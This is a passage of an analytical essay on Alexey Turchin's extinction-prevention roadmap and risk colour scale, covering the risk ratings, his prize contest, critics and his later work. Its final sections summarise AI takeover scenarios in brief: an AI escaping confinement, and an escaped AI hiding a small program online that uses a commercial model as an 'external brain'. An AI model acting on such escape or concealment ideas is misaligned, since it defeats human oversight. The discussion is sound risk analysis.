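Nuclear war illustrates how Turchin and Denkenberger assign a colour to a risk. They cite an estimate that an accidental full-scale war between the United States and Russia has a 0.02 to 7 per cent chance of happening each year. Allowing for nuclear winter and the collapse of civilisation, they put the danger at around 10 per cent this century, and they estimate that a collapse has a one in ten chance of ending in extinction. Multiplying the two gives a 1 per cent risk of extinction, which they colour orange.

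Over a century, the annual estimates of the chance of such a war add up to anything between 2 per cent and near certainty. Even if every such war led to collapse, the chance of extinction would be between 0.2 and 10 per cent. That range fits within the wide band, so the colour would not change.

The one-in-ten estimate is much less secure. The same paper quotes Luke Oman, who has modelled nuclear winter and put the chance that a severe one would leave no survivors at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. With his figures, a 10 per cent chance of war gives at most a 0.001 per cent chance of extinction, on the border between yellow and green. The colour therefore depends mostly on a judgement about whether survivors could recover, and nobody has good data on that.

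### Why AI is red

Red means a probability of 10 per cent or more. Yet in a second table, which sorts risks by size as well as probability, Turchin and Denkenberger put unaligned AI at 1 to 10 per cent. Synthetic biology has the same probability and is orange.

Synthetic biology and AI differ in severity. The paper lists synthetic biology under human extinction and AI under the destruction of all life on Earth, which it treats as worse because no other civilisation could arise here afterwards. All its main placings fit a simple rule in which the colour depends on the probability multiplied by 0.01 for a global catastrophe, 0.1 for a collapse, 1 for human extinction and 10 for the end of all life. The paper gives rough grounds for the two smaller factors but never states the factor of 10, without which AI would be orange.

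A policymaker who hears that AI is red and looks up the red band will overestimate how likely the authors think an AI catastrophe is. The authors themselves misplaced AI in their announcement of the paper, *[Paper] Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks Communication Scale, similar to Torino scale*, where a redesigned picture moved it into the column for human extinction. Turchin corrected the picture after a reader asked why AI would spare other living things.

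Experts can also rate a risk red without estimating its probability. Turchin and Denkenberger allow them to agree on a colour based on how much action they think is necessary, and expected this to happen with AI. But the scale is supposed to help people decide how much to do about a risk. If experts decide that first and choose the colour to match, a policymaker can learn from the colour what they recommend, but it adds no evidence for the recommendation.

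The authors also suggest moving a risk up one colour step if people need to act within about five years. They wrote that AI would be purple if strong AI were sure to appear within 100 years and would probably turn out badly. On current forecasts, the first condition is close to being met, but people still dispute the second.

A reader of the announcement found global warming's low position odd, because some warming this century is very likely. Turchin replied that a global catastrophe should be more like a single event, since otherwise the slow toll of cancer would count as one too. This definition keeps the categories clear, but it can give a danger that kills gradually a lower colour than a sudden one that kills fewer people.

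### What the numbers rest on

The table of sizes and probabilities is a risk matrix, a common tool in business and government. Cox (2008) analysed the mathematics of such tables in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* and found that they can give very different risks the same rating, and can even rate a smaller risk above a larger one. When the worst outcomes are also the rarest, as is often the case with global risks, a matrix can be "worse than useless", leading to worse decisions than choosing at random. Turchin and Denkenberger mention Cox when they discuss the Torino scale, but their own table has the same weaknesses. It rates both a 0.2 per cent and a 9 per cent chance of human extinction orange. It also ranks a 9 per cent chance of human extinction below a 2 per cent chance that all life will end, and that ranking makes sense only if one accepts the hidden factor of ten.

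A more basic problem is that the inputs are individual opinions. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, rated ten ways of estimating existential risks for rigour, handling of uncertainty, ease of use and usefulness. They rated individual opinion low to medium for rigour and very low for handling of uncertainty, though it is easy to produce. They cite Rees's estimate, the one behind Turchin's 50 per cent, as an example of an opinion given without clear reasoning. Turchin's odds for the plans are also one person's opinion. He gives some reasons for each figure but no range, and he doesn't show how the reasons lead to 10 per cent rather than 3 or 30.

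Better methods exist, though none is easy. Beard and colleagues recommend techniques such as Delphi, in which experts give estimates, read an anonymous summary of one another's reasons and then revise. They thought AI was a prime candidate for this because every source they found on its dangers relied on subjective opinion. The blogger titotal describes a survey in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* in which AI experts put the chance of human extinction within five years at anything from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. These estimates run from deep in the white band to the edge of red, so experts might not even agree on a colour.

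The colour scale has one advantage over a bare probability, which is that Turchin and Denkenberger made severity part of the ranking, though they did not explain all the weights. Beard and colleagues deliberately left severity aside. Baum (2020) replied in *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe* that nobody can quantify these risks without it, because the probability depends on how bad an event has to be before it counts.

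### A more recent ranking

Later research supports much of the order but suggests that several of the colour ratings are too high. In *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) reviewed the possible causes of human extinction and their likelihood, and cited a 1 in 120,000 chance that an asteroid more than a kilometre across will hit Earth this century. That chance is low enough for a green rating even without accounting for the possibility that people would survive the impact.

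Supervolcanoes now rank lower as an extinction risk. Turchin and Denkenberger placed them above asteroids partly because they believed the Toba eruption had nearly wiped out humanity 74,000 years ago. Newer evidence suggests it did not, and volcanologists doubt that a single eruption could cause extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh also knows of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could kill everyone by itself. He thinks nuclear war is unlikely to do so directly, although one study estimates that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people. Nuclear war's orange rating is therefore easier to defend as a rating of global catastrophe than of extinction risk. But the review stresses that several disasters together could be worse than any one of them, which is also why Turchin included smaller catastrophes.

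Engineered pathogens and AI remain near the top. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics (orange) and 1 in 10 from unaligned AI (the bottom of red). Other researchers consider extinction from an engineered pathogen extremely unlikely. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, 38 to 51 per cent, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10 per cent chance that advanced AI would cause extinction or something equally bad.

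ÓhÉigeartaigh warns that such figures involve guesswork, so their agreement with Turchin's order is weak support for it. The estimates of the total risk are also far below Turchin's 50 per cent. Ord's is about one in six, and a 2008 survey of experts produced a figure of 19 per cent, which Turchin and Denkenberger had dismissed as too precise to mean much. If Ord is right, carrying out all six of Turchin's main plans would lower the risk from about 17 per cent to 12, assuming that the plans have the odds Turchin gave them and that their outcomes are independent.

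## How readers responded and what followed

### The contest

Turchin called his LessWrong contest an experiment in "reverse crowdfunding". Until the end of 2015, he offered up to ten prizes of 50 dollars, each for the first person to suggest a particular way of preventing extinction that the roadmap lacked. An idea had to be new, rational and consistent with modern science, and Turchin was the only judge.

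Partway through the discussion, Turchin wrote that he had already spent his budget twice over. He wanted to include every good idea in the map, but owning the prize fund gave him a reason to be stingy. The reader he was talking to told him not to worry. That reader's winnings, including a prize that someone else had passed on, came to 150 dollars, which Turchin sent to the Against Malaria Foundation.

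In his 2018 article, Turchin counted 21 ideas from LessWrong and other social networks, out of about 100 he had evaluated. At 50 dollars each they would have cost 1,050 dollars, which fits his remark about the budget, though he did not say that every one won a prize. Most went into the block on decentralised monitoring, the roadmap's main peaceful alternative to a super-UN, so the contest affected the structure of Plan A as well as its length.

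Some of the changes were small. One reader suggested replacing "robust" with "resilient", because a robust system keeps working without changing much, while a resilient one survives by changing how it works. Turchin accepted the word and paid for the suggestion, and "Resilience" is the heading of Plan B1 in the 2018 article. Another reader pointed out that the roadmap did not mention trust, although people need some way to know when to believe scientists. A commenter objected to the phrase "low rivalry" because rivalry makes scientists criticise each other's work. Turchin offered to replace the phrase with productive cooperation between scientists and society, based on trust.

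One reader proposed that a global army should execute anyone who caused a catastrophe, along with their family. Turchin replied that a catastrophe would kill these people and their families anyway. The reader answered that it might not, since a government could immunise the scientists who built its biological weapon. Turchin did not adopt the executions, but they gave him the idea of an international law that would punish people for raising the risk of extinction and reward them for lowering it. He gave a prize for this idea. His archived map lists laws on extinction risks under the super-UN.

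Turchin also gave prizes for proposals to teach children about extinction risks from the age of five and to obstruct dangerous research with paperwork. Education appears in the 2018 article as one way for decentralised monitoring to change people's values. The five steps also came partly from the contest, as Turchin credited a reader called elo with suggesting that steps replace part of the timeline.

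Turchin liked one winning proposal, for groups that would teach amateur biologists about the dangers of their work, but it was not clearly safe. Another reader objected that people already cut off their fingers with table saws, and that trial and error is a bad way to learn about pandemics. This reader wanted dangerous biology to stay expensive and centralised so that governments could watch it. The proposer thought amateurs would avoid the cost by working without safe laboratories. In terms of Shovelain and Turchin's formula, the groups might lower each amateur's chance of causing a catastrophe but raise the number of people able to cause one. Nobody in the discussion had evidence about which effect would be larger.

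### Readers' objections

Two readers complained that the roadmap did not connect its plans to particular risks. One did not know which risks Turchin had in mind, and the other pointed out that many of the plans would create new dangers if they failed. For example, people might engineer a more capable species to look after humanity and end up competing with it. Turchin replied that red boxes under Plan A1 already showed some of these dangers and that a two-dimensional chart has limited room. He added that his map of risks was nearly ready.

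In his reply, Turchin also tried to match plans to risks, and assigned the risks from biotechnology and nanotechnology to international control. By 2018 he had assigned those from nanotechnology and advanced biotechnology to a beneficial superintelligence. International control would be a reason to fund inspectors, while relying on a superintelligence would be a reason to fund AI research, so the missing link between plans and risks mattered for funding decisions as well as layout.

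Another reader thought that parts of Plan A had drifted into things that would merely be good to have, such as planetary mining. Turchin explained that he had added mining for people who believe that running out of oil and other resources is the main risk. He did not think space mining would be useful without nanotechnology. The reader's complaint seems fair, since Turchin had included a measure he doubted to address a risk he did not consider central.

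The most ambitious criticism was that Turchin should have started from the ways systems fail. The reader who made it expected unknown risks and plans to outnumber known ones, so a list of familiar ideas would suffer from availability bias, the habit of giving too much weight to whatever comes easily to mind. The reader instead listed common patterns of failure, including escalation, the overuse of shared resources, and fixes that make a problem worse. Turchin answered that he was trying to escape availability bias by listing every known idea. Such a list helps a planner who would otherwise think only of bunkers, but it cannot include ideas nobody has had. Turchin conceded that a map built on systems or branching scenarios might look completely different, and he thanked the reader for the first suggestions that implied a different map.

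Turchin also replied that he did not know how to fix all these failures without controlling most of the world, which led back to Plan A1. The reader found this idea "extremely dangerous" and asked how local communities might become more resilient from the bottom up. Turchin pointed to the writer David Brin's "transparent society", in which ordinary people would search the web and video feeds for terrorists. This would take surveillance away from a central police force but do little to help a town survive a disaster, which was part of the reader's question.

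The same discussion considered whether risk control could work without a central authority, as Bitcoin works without a central bank. The reader thought that scientists could share the work of prediction but that enforcement would probably need central power. In his 2018 article, Turchin called enforcement the main weakness of decentralised monitoring. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a paper on ways AI could be involved in killing everyone, argues more generally that preventing such a disaster requires somebody to have the power to do so, whether or not that power is centralised. It leaves the question of who should have that power to politics. Turchin could not leave the question out as easily because he was proposing solutions rather than describing dangers.

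The contest also drew criticism. One reader had thought up solutions before reading the roadmap properly and found that it lacked the first several. Other people's suggestions seemed to stay close to what was already there, and the reader doubted that the contest was improving the map much. Turchin replied about the missing list of risks but not about the contest's effect. His answers to other suggestions give the criticism some support, since he rejected several as new names for existing entries, including "devolution", which he considered the same as giving up dangerous science. But these duplicates also suggest that the roadmap already covered many of the ideas its readers were likely to have.

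A proposal for prediction markets, where people would bet on which disasters were most likely, led to a long argument. Turchin doubted that the markets would work because he thought most people's strange ideas about extinction would dominate them. Other readers asked who would bet on a nuclear war and how the winners would collect. A defender replied that subsidies can attract traders and that forecasting markets had already handled questions about flu. Turchin gave the proposer a prize for a different part of the suggestion, preparing for the most probable catastrophe. He took this to mean concentrating on refuges against biological hazards.

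Readers were often friendly. One on LessWrong called the roadmap comprehensive and thought it could become a good resource, but said it needed polish and links to sources. On the EA Forum, a commenter called it "very comprehensive" and recommended alternative foods as a cheaper option than large food stocks. The commenter was probably Denkenberger, who had co-written a book on the subject and seemed to be drawing on its results. Turchin replied with his own ideas, including growing potatoes across all of Russia to feed 30 billion people. The commenter doubted that potatoes could tolerate the strong ultraviolet light after a nuclear war.

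The roadmap's reach was modest. The LessWrong discussion has dozens of comments, but a few readers wrote many of them. Turchin's follow-up maps in 2015 scored between 10 and 21 points each. Of the 11 posts listed as linking to the roadmap, 10 are about his maps and papers.

### A plan without an agent

The roadmap has no one to choose among its options and act on them, so even a complete list of options is not yet a plan. Turchin also admitted in the 2018 article that no plan has international acceptance, and that the people who study extinction risks do not know which of their ideas are best or how to put any of them into practice. Individuals and governments would have to find their own places in the scheme. He still thought that having a plan was better than not having one.

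The roadmap has a more basic problem than a shortage of volunteers. Turchin writes that competing actors will pursue several plans at once unless a global authority, such as a world government or a superintelligent AI, chooses the right one. But Plan A is supposed to create both of these, so neither can exist at the start to decide how to carry it out.

Private actors can do some of the work, and Musk was Turchin's best example. But the article also reports doubts about Musk's choices. Bostrom questioned whether openness was the best approach to AI safety, and a Mars colony would be expensive, fragile and useful against only a few risks. A rich individual can pay for part of the roadmap but has no way to coordinate it with the rest.

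Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, took a narrower approach. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley that studies the dangers of advanced AI. They compare four ways in which governments might respond to it:

- In "Off Switch and Halt", countries build the means to stop dangerous AI development and eventually use them.
- In a "US National Project", the United States races ahead and tries to gain control over AI worldwide.
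- Under "Light-Touch", companies continue with little regulation.
- Under "Threat of Sabotage", countries hold each other back by threatening to interfere with rival projects.

Barnett and Scher rate each scenario for four dangers: losing control of AI, misuse, war, and a harmful order that becomes permanent. They rate the halt low for the first three and medium for the last. Each alternative has at least one high rating, and the US project has three. They therefore recommend the halt, though they admit that it would be difficult to implement and is not a complete strategy. They address their work to American national security officials and AI governance researchers, and offer about 400 research questions.

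The ratings are the judgement of two researchers who already believed that superintelligence would probably lead to extinction if it came soon. Someone who thinks AI will be easy to control would rate the scenarios differently. But the report applies the same criteria to every option and chooses one, which Turchin's article did not do. It also proposes next steps for particular people.

The two schemes overlap despite their different formats. People prepare an off switch before they need it, as Turchin recommends for all his plans. The US project resembles his Plan A2, in which one actor takes over the world. The halt needs international cooperation, so Barnett and Scher still face the problem of the missing agent, though they reduce it by asking governments to agree on one technology instead of every threat to humanity.

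### The critique of techno-utopianism

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) criticise the approach that has dominated the study of existential risk since Bostrom's early papers, which they call techno-utopian. They describe it as a combination of transhumanism, total utilitarianism (the view that the best world has the largest sum of well-being) and strong longtermism, which often prioritises effects on the far future. They argue that few people hold all three beliefs and that it is undemocratic for a small group to plan humanity's survival around them. They do not name Turchin, so their critique applies to him only so far as his work fits this description.

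Cremer and Kemp want researchers to separate the study of extinction from arguments about which futures are most valuable. This part of their critique does not fit Turchin, who had already done something similar by preferring "human extinction risk" to Bostrom's broader term, "existential risk".

Cremer and Kemp's criticism of technological determinism fits Turchin's roadmap better. They object that researchers dismiss the option of stopping dangerous technologies and then recommend developing protective ones first, although nobody can reliably predict decades ahead which inventions will be safe. Turchin assumes exponential progress and counts giving up dangerous science as a bad plan, though he allows bans on particular projects. As an example of successful restraint, Cremer and Kemp cite the 1976 convention against using weather modification as a weapon, which seems to have curtailed further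 research. It shows that states can give up a military technology, but they stand to gain much more from AI than from controlling the weather.

The most serious criticism for the roadmap concerns what Cremer and Kemp call response risk, the danger that a measure against catastrophe will itself do harm. They warn that governments use emergencies to gain powers and then keep them, and that the fear of extinction could justify almost anything. They cite a study of natural disasters in which governments with more emergency powers saw more deaths, even after accounting for the disasters' severity. They also found little evidence that mass surveillance had prevented terrorist attacks in the United States. They add that the institutions that build the most dangerous technologies often also control the surveillance.

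Turchin treated response risk mainly as a drawback to weigh against the benefits of global control, but Cremer and Kemp question whether those benefits exist. Their evidence comes from terrorism and ordinary disasters, so it does not settle whether surveillance could stop an engineered pandemic. It still puts the burden of proof on anyone who, like Turchin, expects every version of Plan A to end in global surveillance.

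Cremer and Kemp recommend putting proposals before citizens' assemblies and bringing a wider range of people into the field. They argue that diverse groups make better judgements and that voters are unlikely to accept measures that might kill them. Turchin also hoped for a super-UN based on world democracy, but he drew up the plan first and expected democracy to come later. His contest brought in outside ideas, though mostly from people who already read forums about such subjects, and he had the final say. His remark about the public's strange ideas suggests he would not have trusted a citizens' assembly to choose.

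### From maps to papers

Turchin later turned several of the maps into academic papers. In 2018, he and Denkenberger developed Plan C's idea of leaving records on the Moon into an article in *Acta Astronautica*. The July 2015 map of ways AI could fail covers the same subject as their longer study, *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which sorts several dozen scenarios by the stage of AI development at which each could happen.

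Some catastrophes could occur before an AI begins to improve itself, and others during its rapid rise, while it is using various tools to escape confinement. An AI that had already taken over the world might pursue plainly wrong goals, or goals that were meant to be friendly but had a flaw. It might also stop working because of a technical fault, which would be disastrous if people had come to depend on it. Turchin and Denkenberger concluded that no single solution would make AI safe and that each stage needs its own precautions. Sorting the dangers by stage is more useful than a plain list because a developer can see which ones belong to the present stage. It also casts doubt on treating Friendly AI as one box on the roadmap, since correct goals would not prevent disasters before an AI takes over or technical faults afterwards.

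Turchin also mapped the field in *The map of organizations, sites and people involved in x-risks prevention*, noting three earlier attempts, one of which already had many dead links. He found that small organisations courted the large ones and ignored each other, and that several had nearly the same goals. In his view, the field lacked a shared forum for developing ideas, a journal for reviewing the best of them and a wiki for collecting the results. Each group published its own research and hoped that somebody would read it. He relied on public statements, so he may have missed private cooperation.

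The AISafety.com map, which began in 2023, covers only AI safety, in 16 categories. Its maintainers handle upkeep by inviting corrections, keeping a searchable list and moving discontinued projects to a "graveyard". When a reader asked why one organisation was missing, they added it. Turchin accepted corrections too, but his maps were PDFs that depended on one person's time and interest.

### Later use and Turchin's recent views

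Citations of the roadmap itself are hard to find, but later researchers have cited Turchin's more conventional academic work. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) cites the classification he wrote with Denkenberger. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cites a 2019 paper, with Turchin among its 14 authors, on the long-term future of civilisation. A journal article is easier to cite than a chart, so citations may understate how many people read the roadmap. There is no sign that any government or large organisation adopted it.

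Turchin's attention moved towards AI and digital immortality. proto.life's *5 Ways to Save Humanity from a Malicious AI* (2021) introduced him to a wider audience as a transhumanist who planned to outsmart a future AI. In *Sideloading* (2024), Turchin and Sitelew described how to build a model of a living person by giving a language model a book-length prompt about them and correcting it with that person's help. They called this the only technology for immortality that worked in 2024. The paper listed Turchin's affiliations as Open Longevity and Digital Immortality Now, not the foundation.

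One of the roadmap's least likely ideas, sending messages to aliens, also returned in a new form. In November 2025, Miller and avturchin (2025), the latter being Turchin's forum name, proposed broadcasting a warning to aliens in *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create*. They feared that a hostile AI on Earth might transmit a copy of itself, which would take over any civilisation that ran the code. A warning sent while people still controlled the transmitters might prevent this. Turchin hoped that it would also improve humanity's bargaining position, because an AI could not be sure who had heard the message. A reader asked how much energy it would take to send a detectable signal in every direction. In 2015 Turchin had called messages to aliens dangerous and said that people should send them only if everything else failed, whereas he now suggested sending one in advance.

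His short posts as avturchin have also focused more on AI. In one, he argues that nuclear war and biological risks can no longer explain why the universe seems empty of other civilisations. If most civilisations destroy themselves, he thinks AI is the only remaining possible cause, though not a good one, because a hostile AI could itself spread through space. He concludes that the main obstacle to civilisations like ours probably lies in the past. This is mildly encouraging for humanity in general, but it does not show that AI is safe.

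Another post, apparently from 2026, concerns an incident at OpenAI, though Turchin does not say that an AI escaped. He argues that if one ever reaches the internet, people should assume it is still there unless they can prove otherwise, which would be almost impossible. It might hide a small program that uses a larger commercial model as its "external brain". The roadmap's rule is to move to Plan B when Plan A fails, but if an AI hides well enough, people might not be able to tell that Plan A has failed.
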